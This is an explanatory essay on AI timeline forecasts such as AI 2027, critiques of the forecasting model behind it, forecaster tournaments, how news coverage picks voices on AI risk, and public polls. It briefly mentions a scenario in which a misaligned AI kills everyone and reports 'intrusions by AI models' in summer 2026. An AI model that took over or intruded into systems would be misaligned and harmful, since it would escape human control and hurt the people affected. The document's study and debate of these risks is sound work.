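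The AI 2027 website gives readers reasons to trust its authors. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had written an earlier scenario in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, predicting that models would reason step by step in writing, that the United States would restrict exports of AI chips, and that training runs would cost $100 million. Eli Lifland ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting programme run by RAND, an American research institute. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote AI 2027 to make it engaging, told his readers in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the 2021 post could pass for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years that followed. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) also described Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI and Lifland's record before it turned to the forecast. Goldman thought track records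 might be a novice's best evidence, but one successful scenario is a short record, and that scenario "got many things wrong", according to the website.

Lifland's account in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) indicates that the story's year came from Kokotajlo's judgement. The two began writing in early 2024, when Kokotajlo thought AGI as likely as not by 2027. They forecast computing power early and copied the numbers into the story, but they built the timelines model late, when moving the plot to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a great deal of rewriting. The model served mainly as "an explanation of our reasoning", and work on it helped persuade Kokotajlo, two months before publication, that 2028 was a better estimate. The story was published with supplements on timelines, computing power, AI goals and other subjects, and many readers assumed that the year had been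 calculated first and the story written around it.

Lifland says a scenario feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument. Each added detail makes a forecast less likely to come true, because every detail has to be right, but it can make the forecast seem more likely. In 1982 Kahneman and Tversky asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations the next year. They asked another group how likely it was that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The second group gave the higher probability, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. Lifland recalls that "AI 2027" gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that its AI develops. He also thinks it less than 50% likely that a misaligned AI would kill everyone, although people remember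 this part of the story best.

Readers can judge "AI 2027" as a model, by whether its curves fit the data, or as a story, by whether events could unfold that way. Many have treated it as a prophecy and are waiting to see what happens in 2027. Lifland accepts that the title encouraged this.

### What critics found in the model

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the timelines model. The model relies on METR's "time horizon", which is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that an AI can complete with a given reliability. At 80% reliability the horizon was then about 15 minutes. The forecasters estimated how long it would take to grow until AI could replace the best human programmers, a threshold that Lifland put at ten years. They gave roughly a 40% chance that growth would be "superexponential", with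 the first doubling taking 4.5 months and each later one taking 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for n doublings is then

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

However many doublings occur, the total time never exceeds 45 months, so the curve reaches an infinite time horizon in under four years from any starting point. Growing from 15 minutes to ten working years, or about 20,000 hours, takes 16 doublings and 37 months. An AI that could manage only 15 nanoseconds of work would need 52 doublings, but would get there just eight months later. A curve can be absurd at its extremes and still be useful over a short range, and moving from one-year to two-year tasks plausibly requires fewer new skills than moving from one-day to two-day tasks. But the forecasters assumed the 10% figure rather than deriving it from data.

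Titotal also found that the authors had fitted a curve to scores on a test of AI research skills, but that their simulation instead used dates they had chosen by judgement. Titotal then drew six curves that all arguably fitted METR's measurements. On some, the superhuman programmer arrived within about a year, and on one it never arrived.

Kokotajlo and Lifland paid titotal a $500 bounty, dropped one of their arguments, and admitted that a graph they had publicised did not represent the model's typical results. They defended using judgement where data are missing, and said nobody had published a better model. Lifland told the AXRP podcast that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found real problems, but that titotal was too dismissive of this kind of work. In July 2025, the corrections helped move Lifland's median forecast for AGI from 2031 to 2033.

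A model can be the best available and still not be good enough to rely on. Titotal's critique removed much of the apparent mathematical support for 2027, but it did not show that the year was wrong. The remaining support was the judgement of a few people with good records, which is some evidence, but weaker than many readers thought they had.

### Five revisions in nineteen months

| Date | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI | Main reason given |
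|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | "AI 2027" published |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | For Lifland, corrections to the model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | A new model |
| April 2026 | About 1.5 years earlier | About 1.5 years earlier | Faster progress in coding |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | New methods based on programmers' productivity and company revenue |
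| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028, across all the authors | As for Kokotajlo | METR's investigation of Anthropic |

In January 2026 the Guardian reported that a "leading AI expert" had delayed his timeline for humanity's possible destruction. The AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that reporters had compared its old most likely year with its new median, and had attributed Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo. The most likely year and the median can be far apart. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the other 50% thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029, and there is a 75% chance that 2027 will end without AGI. Comparing the two would suggest a delay of more than two years even though the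 forecaster had not changed his mind.

Kokotajlo's median had moved by more than two years, and the project admits that it had not displayed the medians prominently. In November 2025 it added a note to the website explaining that 2027 was only the most likely year, but few readers will look for such a note in a document called "AI 2027".

By April the forecasts were moving the other way. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) cited METR's measurements of faster progress and the impressive performance of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and wrote, "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" In August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that their original method had "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to full automation of coding. They added other methods, and their dates became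 slightly earlier.

The largest change came on November 10, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027. The term means, roughly, AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Their main evidence was an 11-week investigation in which METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had been improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate on a combined score from many tests. METR guessed that AI itself now accounted for about 80% of the extra speed. Lifland and colleagues therefore estimated that AI had raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times normal (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), which put actual progress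 five months ahead of "AI 2027".

This estimate is fragile. METR's 95% interval for the 1.9 ran from 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. The 80% was an acknowledged guess, and the public version of the report omits the evidence for ruling out faster growth in computing power as the cause. If the true speed-up were 1.5 and AI accounted for half of the extra, AI's contribution would be 1.25, not 1.7. Lifland and colleagues also disclosed that less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given under a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. Their model had been too slow, which counts against the view that they always exaggerate but is also a reason to doubt the model.

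### Updating or failed prophecy

The next day a blogger announced that "the AI prophets of doom have updated their timelines". Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, accepts that the forecasters are sincere and does not try to judge whether they are right. He thinks their calm wording and tidy charts make ordinary people doubt that they mean it, because someone who truly expected the apocalypse would be frantic. Precision that reassures specialists can therefore make a forecaster less credible to other audiences. However, 凤凰网 reports that when Kokotajlo shared the forecast on X, he wrote that he felt fear, sadness and anger.

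A changed date alone is not enough to tell whether a forecaster is honest. Honest forecasters state their uncertainty in advance, name the evidence that changed their minds, and revise in whichever direction it points. Failed prophets wait until the day has passed, then set a new one or claim that the prophecy came true invisibly. The AI Futures Project does well on these tests. It said in April 2025 that it was unsure of the year, changed its forecasts long before 2027, and moved them both later and earlier.

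In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario and estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of its predicted pace, which they later raised to about 75%. The scenario predicted that the best AI would score 85% on the coding test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. It predicted that OpenAI's annualised revenue would reach $18 billion, and the actual figure was about $20 billion. Progress on METR's time horizon was at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the original model but 66% of the pace on the faulty graph they had publicised, so readers who trusted the graph got a worse forecast than the model had made. They chose how to combine these measures, but they published every prediction and result in a spreadsheet, so critics can combine them differently.

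Someone who honestly revises a forecast whenever the evidence changes may still fail to predict anything. Forecasting researchers measure skill with rules such as the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not. If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, someone who gave that event a 30% chance gets a penalty of 0.09, and someone who gave it 70% gets 0.49. Lifland and colleagues will therefore receive a much larger penalty for a miss now that they call the event likely. Their forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". That condition is reasonable, but they will need to define it, because prophets have often explained a failed prediction by saying that their warning averted the disaster.

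### "AI as Normal Technology"

In the same month as "AI 2027", the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the essay "AI as Normal Technology". They compared AI to electricity and the internet, and expected it to transform the economy over decades. They argued that companies, workers and regulators need time to change how they operate, however fast laboratories improve their models. The word "normal" makes this view sound like the default and places the burden of proof on anyone who expects something stranger, but predicting that change will take decades is as much a forecast as predicting that it will take two years. The essay tells no story about particular characters or companies and gives no year. The lack of a date makes its forecast attract less attention and harder to prove wrong.

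Narayanan and Kapoor made some predictions that could fail, including that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. The prediction looks much weaker than it did in 2025, though it has not plainly failed, because equalling people is not the same as clearly outperforming them.

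Their central claim has held up better. Todd (2026) says in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment. A new mathematical proof is only weak evidence against them, because they distinguished what models can do from how quickly society puts it to use. The claim would be wrong if AI automated most office work within a few years. In November 2025 they and their rivals wrote a joint post, which the AI Futures Project lists as "Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology". Both sides agreed that a strong form of AGI, if it arrived soon, would not be a normal technology. Much of their dispute is therefore about timing, which events over the next few years can settle.

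### Who has earned belief

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts of the cold war disagreed fundamentally about how it was going. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, says this made Tetlock wonder what the word "expert" meant. Tetlock began scoring forecasts, and later identified people he called superforecasters, who forecast world events consistently well whatever their credentials.

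The Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock helped to found, brought superforecasters and specialists together in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022. The 169 participants made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, first alone and then in teams, and the institute rewarded both accuracy and persuasive arguments. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. Each group had reason to doubt the other's judgment. People who choose to study extinction probably found it plausible to begin with, while superforecasters had earned their reputations on questions that usually resolved within a year or two and rarely concerned new technology.

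By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's short-range questions. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had performed equally well overall, but that both had underestimated AI progress. The median superforecaster expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. Google DeepMind's system reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

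*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) says the institute's monthly panel aims to map the full range of expert and public opinion. In a survey that closed in May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, expected this to happen in 2050. Superforecasters said 2047. The definition requires AI to outperform 90% of professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour. Kokotajlo and Lifland's definition is, if anything, harder to meet, since their AI must at least match the top experts, so the definitions do not explain why the panel's date is more than 20 years later than theirs. The panel answered before METR's investigation of Anthropic, which may account for a little of the difference.

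AI came close to another of the panel's forecasts within weeks. The median expert expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had reached 3.1 hours. But the panellists were also coming to expect a larger impact from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them to rate its impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which credit cards are a 7 and the rise of humans is a 10. Over nine months, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06.

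| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026 | Todd, bolder than most of the panel | 94% by September 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics around 2054 | Median AI researcher, surveyed in December 2024 | OpenAI announced a solution to one Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and AI helped to prove another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November |
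| Largest AI company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026 | "AI 2027" | Anthropic was earning about $65 billion |
| AI writes 90% of code by 2025 | Dario Amodei | Missed |
| AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Elon Musk | Missed |
| No large effects on GDP or employment by now | Most forecasters, including Todd | Correct so far |

Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI over the past 18 months, superforecasters and the public most of all. He says only company leaders were too optimistic, and that allowing six to 18 months for whatever they promised in six would have worked well. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives nearly the opposite impression, with only one of five settled forecasts coming true. The ledger collects highly publicized predictions, including Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would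 make radiologists obsolete, whereas Todd mostly scores forecasts of test results and revenue by people who were trying to be careful. Both can be right, because the boldest dates failed while the typical forecast was too cautious. Anyone who wants to discredit either group of forecasters can therefore do so by choosing which forecasts to count.

### From benchmarks to extinction

The record since 2022 favours people who expected fast progress, but test scores are evidence mainly about timelines, and much less about the danger of extinction. Suppose a superforecaster reached 0.38% by giving AGI a 38% chance of arriving by 2100 and a 1% chance of causing extinction if it did. If recent progress convinced her that AGI was certain, her estimate would rise to 1%, a third of the experts' 3%. To reach their figure, she would have to change her mind about whether people can control such systems,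 and mathematics test scores are weak evidence about that.

Forecasts about AI also tend to succeed or fail together. When progress is fast, a person who expected it will be right about coding, mathematics and revenue at once, so ten correct answers may amount to little more than one good guess. Skill on one kind of question also may not carry over to another. Alexander considers this the main open problem for the new AI forecasters, which have done well on ordinary questions but have not proved reliable on others, such as what would follow if some event occurred. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions. Forecasting platforms were generally well calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time, but their forecasts were systematically biased in some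 highly consequential areas.

Even waiting until 2100 would give little evidence about which of the tournament's two groups was right. The superforecasters gave humanity a 99.62% chance of avoiding extinction from AI by then, and the experts gave it 97%. If humanity survives, Goldman's ratio will be 99.62 to 97, or about 1.03, in the superforecasters' favour. Someone who began at even odds between the two groups should then be less than 51% confident that the superforecasters were right.

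## How news coverage selects voices and what it does to audiences

Most people hear about AI from journalists, not directly from forecasts or surveys. Journalists choose which warnings and forecasts to report, whom to ask about them and how to introduce those people. Researchers have counted such choices in thousands of articles and tested a few of their effects on readers. The counts are already dated. Several cover only articles published before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the most recent ends in October 2024, almost two years before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic.

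### What counts as news

A product launch gives reporters a date, a press release and an executive to interview, while a danger that may be years away gives them none of these. *An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 study by Brennen and Nielsen from the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism in Oxford, analysed eight months of reporting on AI in six mainstream British outlets. According to the Institute's summary, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives, including running shoes and sex robots. Journalists rarely asked whether AI was the best solution to the problem it was supposed to solve.

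*Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) examines a sample of 399 articles that five large papers published between January 2009 and September 2018. Business was the most common main topic, at 35% of articles. Reporters built 61% of the articles around a single event or example, while 27% mainly discussed AI in general terms. Articles about threats from AI were more likely to be general. Reporters gave less detail about threats to human existence than about lost jobs or privacy, so readers could have learned that some people feared AI without learning how those people thought it would do harm.

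Coxon's resignation in 2026 suited reporters much better because it gave them a named person, a date and a post to quote. The intrusions by AI models that summer also gave them events to cover. The same reporting habits that had kept the subject out of the news for years could therefore bring it in very quickly, even though the arguments for the danger had changed much less than the amount of coverage.

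Journalists can also leave a dispute out of the news altogether. Dandurand and colleagues studied Canadian national news outlets to explain why coverage of AI normally conveyed so little of the controversy found in research and policy debates. They use the term "freezing out" for the processes that cool such a controversy down. Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, describes similar findings from a Canadian report, which found that the country's press treated AI more as business news than as science and included "very few critical voices". Readers who see no disagreement in the news may assume that the experts agree.

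### Who gets quoted, and as what

In the British study, people from industry made up 33% of the distinct sources, almost twice the share from universities and six times the share from government. The institute's summary describes the figure as a third of articles, but Nielsen, who worked on the study, gives it as a third of sources. Chuan and colleagues counted articles instead, and found that 64.7% cited somebody from a business, 29.1% a scientist and 23.6% another kind of expert, such as an ethicist. Because the two studies used different units, the American figure does not show that American reporters relied on companies twice as heavily as British reporters did.

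Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, asked whether tone varied with the choice of sources. They analysed 208 articles published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022. They recorded whether the people quoted had a stake in the AI product under discussion, rather than simply separating companies from universities. A professor describing her own system has a stake in it, even if nobody is selling it.

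| Whom the article quoted | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake, and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Nobody with a stake, or nobody at all | 41 | 12% | 71% |

The differences are large, but the quotations may not have caused them. A reporter will call the inventor for a story about a promising medical tool and the suspect's lawyer for one about a wrongful arrest. The subject of the story would then explain both the choice of source and the tone. Separating the effect of the quotations from that of the subject would require comparing stories about the same product that quoted different people.

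Journalists can also supply the criticism themselves. Among articles that quoted only people with a stake, 38% of those in the New York Times still emphasised costs, compared with 7% in the Wall Street Journal. Vicsek and colleagues found that the passages about costs contained the reporters' own negative opinions.

People from companies appeared in 155 of the 208 articles, politicians and officials in 35, former company employees in 32 and activists in only eight. Seven of the eight articles with activists emphasised costs, as did 18 of the 32 with former employees. These groups overlap. Vicsek and colleagues give Timnit Gebru as an example of a critical voice and describe her as a former co-leader of Google's ethical AI team. A reporter could just as accurately call her a computer scientist, the founder of a research institute or a campaigner. "Computer scientist" suggests knowledge, "former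 employee" suggests inside information and perhaps a grievance, and "campaigner" suggests that she had already made up her mind.

The same choice arises with people who warn about extinction. Writing in Freethink, the media researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt objects that journalists quote them without mentioning the rationalist and effective altruist movements or the billionaires who finance them. She wants reporters to ask who is giving a warning, what ideas shaped it and who pays for the speaker's work. She also suggests that they confront Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety about his organisation's lobbying. These are good questions because the answers would help readers judge whether ten people who agree reached their opinions independently. But she asks them mainly about one side. A reporter could also put them to an executive who says that AI will cure cancer, and the table above suggests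 that readers in 2021 and 2022 would have benefited.

### How to balance two sides

Reporters who cannot judge a technical dispute often quote someone from each side. This protects them from accusations of bias, but it can mislead readers about what experts think. In a 2004 study, Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined 636 articles on global warming published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were contributing to the warming and to the view that natural variation alone could explain it. Climate scientists had largely settled that question, so the balanced articles made it look far more open than it was.

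AI researchers disagree about whether advanced AI could cause extinction. In the AI Impacts survey, about half put the chance at 5% or more and many put it close to zero, so a reporter who quotes both a worried researcher and an unworried one is reflecting a real disagreement. But a producer who invites Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero, gets a lively argument in which neither guest represents the median estimate of 5%. Viewers may conclude that they have to choose between certain doom and no danger.

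A programme with only two guests leaves no room for a third opinion. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous but far off disagrees with both a guest who expects disaster in three years and a guest who says the danger is fiction. Researchers who study discrimination by existing systems may think the programme should have been about something else. Weiss-Blatt similarly criticises coverage that offers only salvation or destruction, although her own essay divides people into optimists who "build" and doomsayers who want to stop them.

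### Two opposite complaints about the press

Weiss-Blatt's main criticism is that the press amplifies fears of extinction. She points to TIME's June 2023 cover, which read "THE END OF HUMANITY", and to an analysis of British headlines from early 2023, which found that only 13% concerned positive uses of AI. She also thinks alarming stories attract more readers. A Guardian journalist reported that an article on AI's worst-case scenarios had drawn five times as many readers as one on its best-case scenarios, and an essay warning of "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the Financial Times website the day it appeared.

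Nielsen takes the opposite view, arguing that, overall, journalists follow the industry's lead and often take its claims at face value. He cites the British and Canadian research and a review of 30 published studies, most of which found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". He accepts that some coverage is sensational and that British headlines after ChatGPT swung between promises and warnings of danger.

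The samples from before ChatGPT mostly support Nielsen, though they show little of the wild enthusiasm associated with hype. Of the articles Vicsek and colleagues studied, 46% emphasised benefits and 37% costs. Few used grandiose language, and more described AI as a disappointment than as a revolution. More than half mentioned the technology's shortcomings. Only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and the terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" hardly appeared except when somebody was criticising them. The press of 2021 and 2022 was favourable to AI products but cautious about large claims, such as forecasts of imminent superintelligence.

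*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) has the broadest count of news articles that mention AI harms for the period after ChatGPT. The researchers collected English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find and classify the harms mentioned. Of 42,853 articles, 16,312 mentioned at least one harm.

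| Kind of risk | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as abusive images | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Existential risk ranked fifth of the six categories of harm, appearing in 7.2% of the articles that mentioned a harm. That is about 1,180 articles, or under 3% of everything collected, since most articles mentioned no harm. These numbers are rough. When Allaham and colleagues compared the model's labels with their own on 1,060 examples, the model scored 0.60 on a combined measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. They also dropped six other categories that the model detected less well, so existential risk might rank lower on a full list. Their software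 could not read most articles behind paywalls.

Still, an error large enough to make extinction the leading topic is very unlikely. Weiss-Blatt's evidence comes mainly from a few months in 2023, when the pause letter and the extinction statement were in the news, and an average over almost three years would hide a short burst of alarm. She is also concerned with prominence, which a count of articles cannot measure. If 7% of articles about AI's harms concern extinction and each gets five times as many readers as any other, they would account for about 27% of the total readership. The Guardian's figure compared only two articles, so the true multiple could be much lower, but readers may well encounter the subject more often than its share of articles suggests.

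The two complaints also overlap more than the people making them suggest. In the British study, 12% of articles mentioned Elon Musk, who was both a technology executive and the best-known person warning about AI. When the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the extinction statement in 2023, newspapers that covered it were both repeating a warning of doom and following the industry's lead. Coverage that relies on executives will be optimistic when they are promoting products and alarmed when they are frightened. None of these samples covers 2026, so they cannot show which tone prevailed after the summer's intrusions.

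### Left and right

Brennen and Nielsen found that in 2018, right-leaning British newspapers were already stressing economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning ones stressed ethics and discrimination. In the 27 countries, existential risk appeared in 9.1% of the articles about harms from right-wing outlets and 6.8% of those from left-wing outlets. Environmental risk was more common in the left-wing outlets' articles, at 2.4% compared with 0.7%.

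*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same researchers, covers six countries over the same period and examines American outlets more closely. GPT-4o was much more accurate here, scoring 0.90 against human labels on 300 examples. But the classification scheme has no category for existential risk. It groups extinction with ordinary malfunctions under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which 20% of the American articles mentioned, so that figure doesn't measure concern about extinction. In the paper's examples from this category, right-wing outlets wrote about AI annihilating humankind, while left-wing outlets wrote about chatbots whose crude safeguards were easy to break.

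Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36% of articles from right-wing outlets and 25% of those from left-wing ones, but the examples differed. Right-wing outlets complained that Google's Gemini had depicted America's founding fathers as people of colour and that ChatGPT was biased against conservatives. Left-wing outlets reported on mortgage software that discriminated against Black and other minority applicants, and on a facial recognition error that led police to arrest a woman who was eight months pregnant. Allaham and colleagues see signs in this difference that AI risk is becoming a partisan subject. Right-wing outlets published only about 6% of the 7,893 American articles in the study, so a few busy outlets could have shaped that group's results.

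### What extinction headlines do to readers

Critics often say that extinction warnings distract people from harms AI is already causing. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim on 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

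Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants at random into four groups. One group read five headlines with opening paragraphs about catastrophic risks from AI, another read five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about benefits. The control group read nothing. The researchers had asked ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

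The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, on a scale from 1 to 5. These are modest effects, about 7% and 6% of the scale's range. On a 10-point scale the increase was 0.31, which was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The correction matters because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and about three would be expected to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if none were true.

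The results for present harms were mixed. In the first experiment, the extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause present harms by 0.18 points out of 5. In the second, people rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower out of 10, as the distraction argument predicts, but after correction this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third experiment had more participants and did not reproduce the drop. Ratings rose by 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. The published figures imply a 95% interval from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A small distraction effect is therefore still possible, but the third experiment does not support a large one.

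In every group, people rated present harms as more likely than existential ones. Hoes and Gilardi report no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a fair summary and a weaker claim than the title of their article. Hoes is similarly careful in the AlphaGalileo press release *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying only that people who talk about distant dangers do not necessarily make others less alert to current ones.

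Participants could give every danger a high rating because worrying about one did not stop them from worrying about another. Editors and legislators have to choose. A newspaper has one front page, and a committee that devotes its only hearing of the month to superintelligence cannot use it for facial recognition. Reading five headlines in one sitting also differs from months of repeated coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of research, therefore treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but not in institutions, where funding, expertise and regulators' attention are limited. The few laws and funding records that Swoboda and colleagues examined do not settle whether institutions are distracted.

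A headline can make people more worried without making them act. Trippenbach and colleagues tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise them. Existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group. This is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's result, because they measured what people believed about AI, while Trippenbach and colleagues measured how well a message might move people to act. The finding also suggests that an organisation trying to win supporters would choose different stories from a newspaper trying to win readers.

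### Does it matter who gives the warning?

Both teams varied the message but not the speaker, so their results cannot show whether people are more likely to believe a warning from a professor, an executive or an employee who has just resigned. Much of the public argument about AI assumes that the speaker matters a great deal.

In 1951 the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles attributed to different sources. Some students were told that an article on whether engineers could already build an atomic-powered submarine was by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others that it came from the Soviet newspaper Pravda. Across four topics, articles attributed to trusted sources changed more minds at first. Four weeks later the difference had almost disappeared, apparently because students still remembered the argument but no longer connected it with its source.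 Later experiments have reproduced this fading only under some conditions. If it also happens with statements about AI risk, a famous signatory may influence readers most on the day a statement appears.

It is also unclear how much authority AI scientists bring to a warning. Dror Walter, Yotam Ophir and colleagues reported in PNAS Nexus in 2025 that Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, largely because of worries about unintended consequences. Views of AI scientists were less politically divided than views of climate scientists. People who distrust AI scientists may still believe their warnings, because someone who already thinks AI scientists are reckless may readily believe one who says that his colleagues are gambling with people's lives.

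Audiences can become more worried about AI risk even when they also hear an opposing speaker. At a Harvard event on AI risk, the audience heard a talk followed by a two-sided conversation. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median estimate of existential risk from AI developed without restraint rose from 50% to 70%. Estimates changed less among people who already knew the subject well. Afterwards, 96% agreed that the risk should be a global priority. Because everyone attended the same event, there is no way to tell how much estimates would have changed after the talk alone, or after a conversation with a more persuasive sceptic. The audience was also already unusually worried before the event.

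### Polls before and after September 2026

Well before Coxon resigned, 53% of Americans said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), which cites an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 adults for Yahoo News. In the same poll, 63% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to advance beyond human control. Yet 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

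Figures reported after the resignation were higher. On September 16, 2026, Common Dreams published *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), and The Express Tribune published *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), which reported that about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival.

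The rise from 53% to 63% to 73% is not good evidence that news coverage made people more worried, because the pollsters asked about different things. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance would not call it likely, might call it a moderate risk, and could reasonably be concerned about it. That person would count as unworried in the first poll and worried in the last without having changed their mind. The first two September reports may also describe the same survey, in which case they should count once.

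Repeating a question is a better way to detect change. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers from 2023 and 2026. Concern among liberals rose from 42% to 61%, while concern among conservatives barely moved, from 45% to 44%. A comparison across three years cannot isolate the effect of one month's news. Up to 2024, right-wing outlets had also given existential risk a larger share of their coverage of AI's harms, yet it was liberals who became more worried. Their concern may have more to do with distrust of technology companies, or of a government friendly to those companies, than with how often their newspapers mentioned extinction, but these figures are not enough to tell.

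News outlets also select what to emphasize when they report polls. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) described a Politico poll in which most Americans accepted that AI could destroy humanity, which doesn't necessarily mean they were terrified of it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September 2026, ran under a calmer headline about Americans wanting to slow AI development but not stop it. Its respondents were optimistic about scientific advances and worried about jobs. Quinnipiac's respondents were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humanity, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

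## What credibility does to funding

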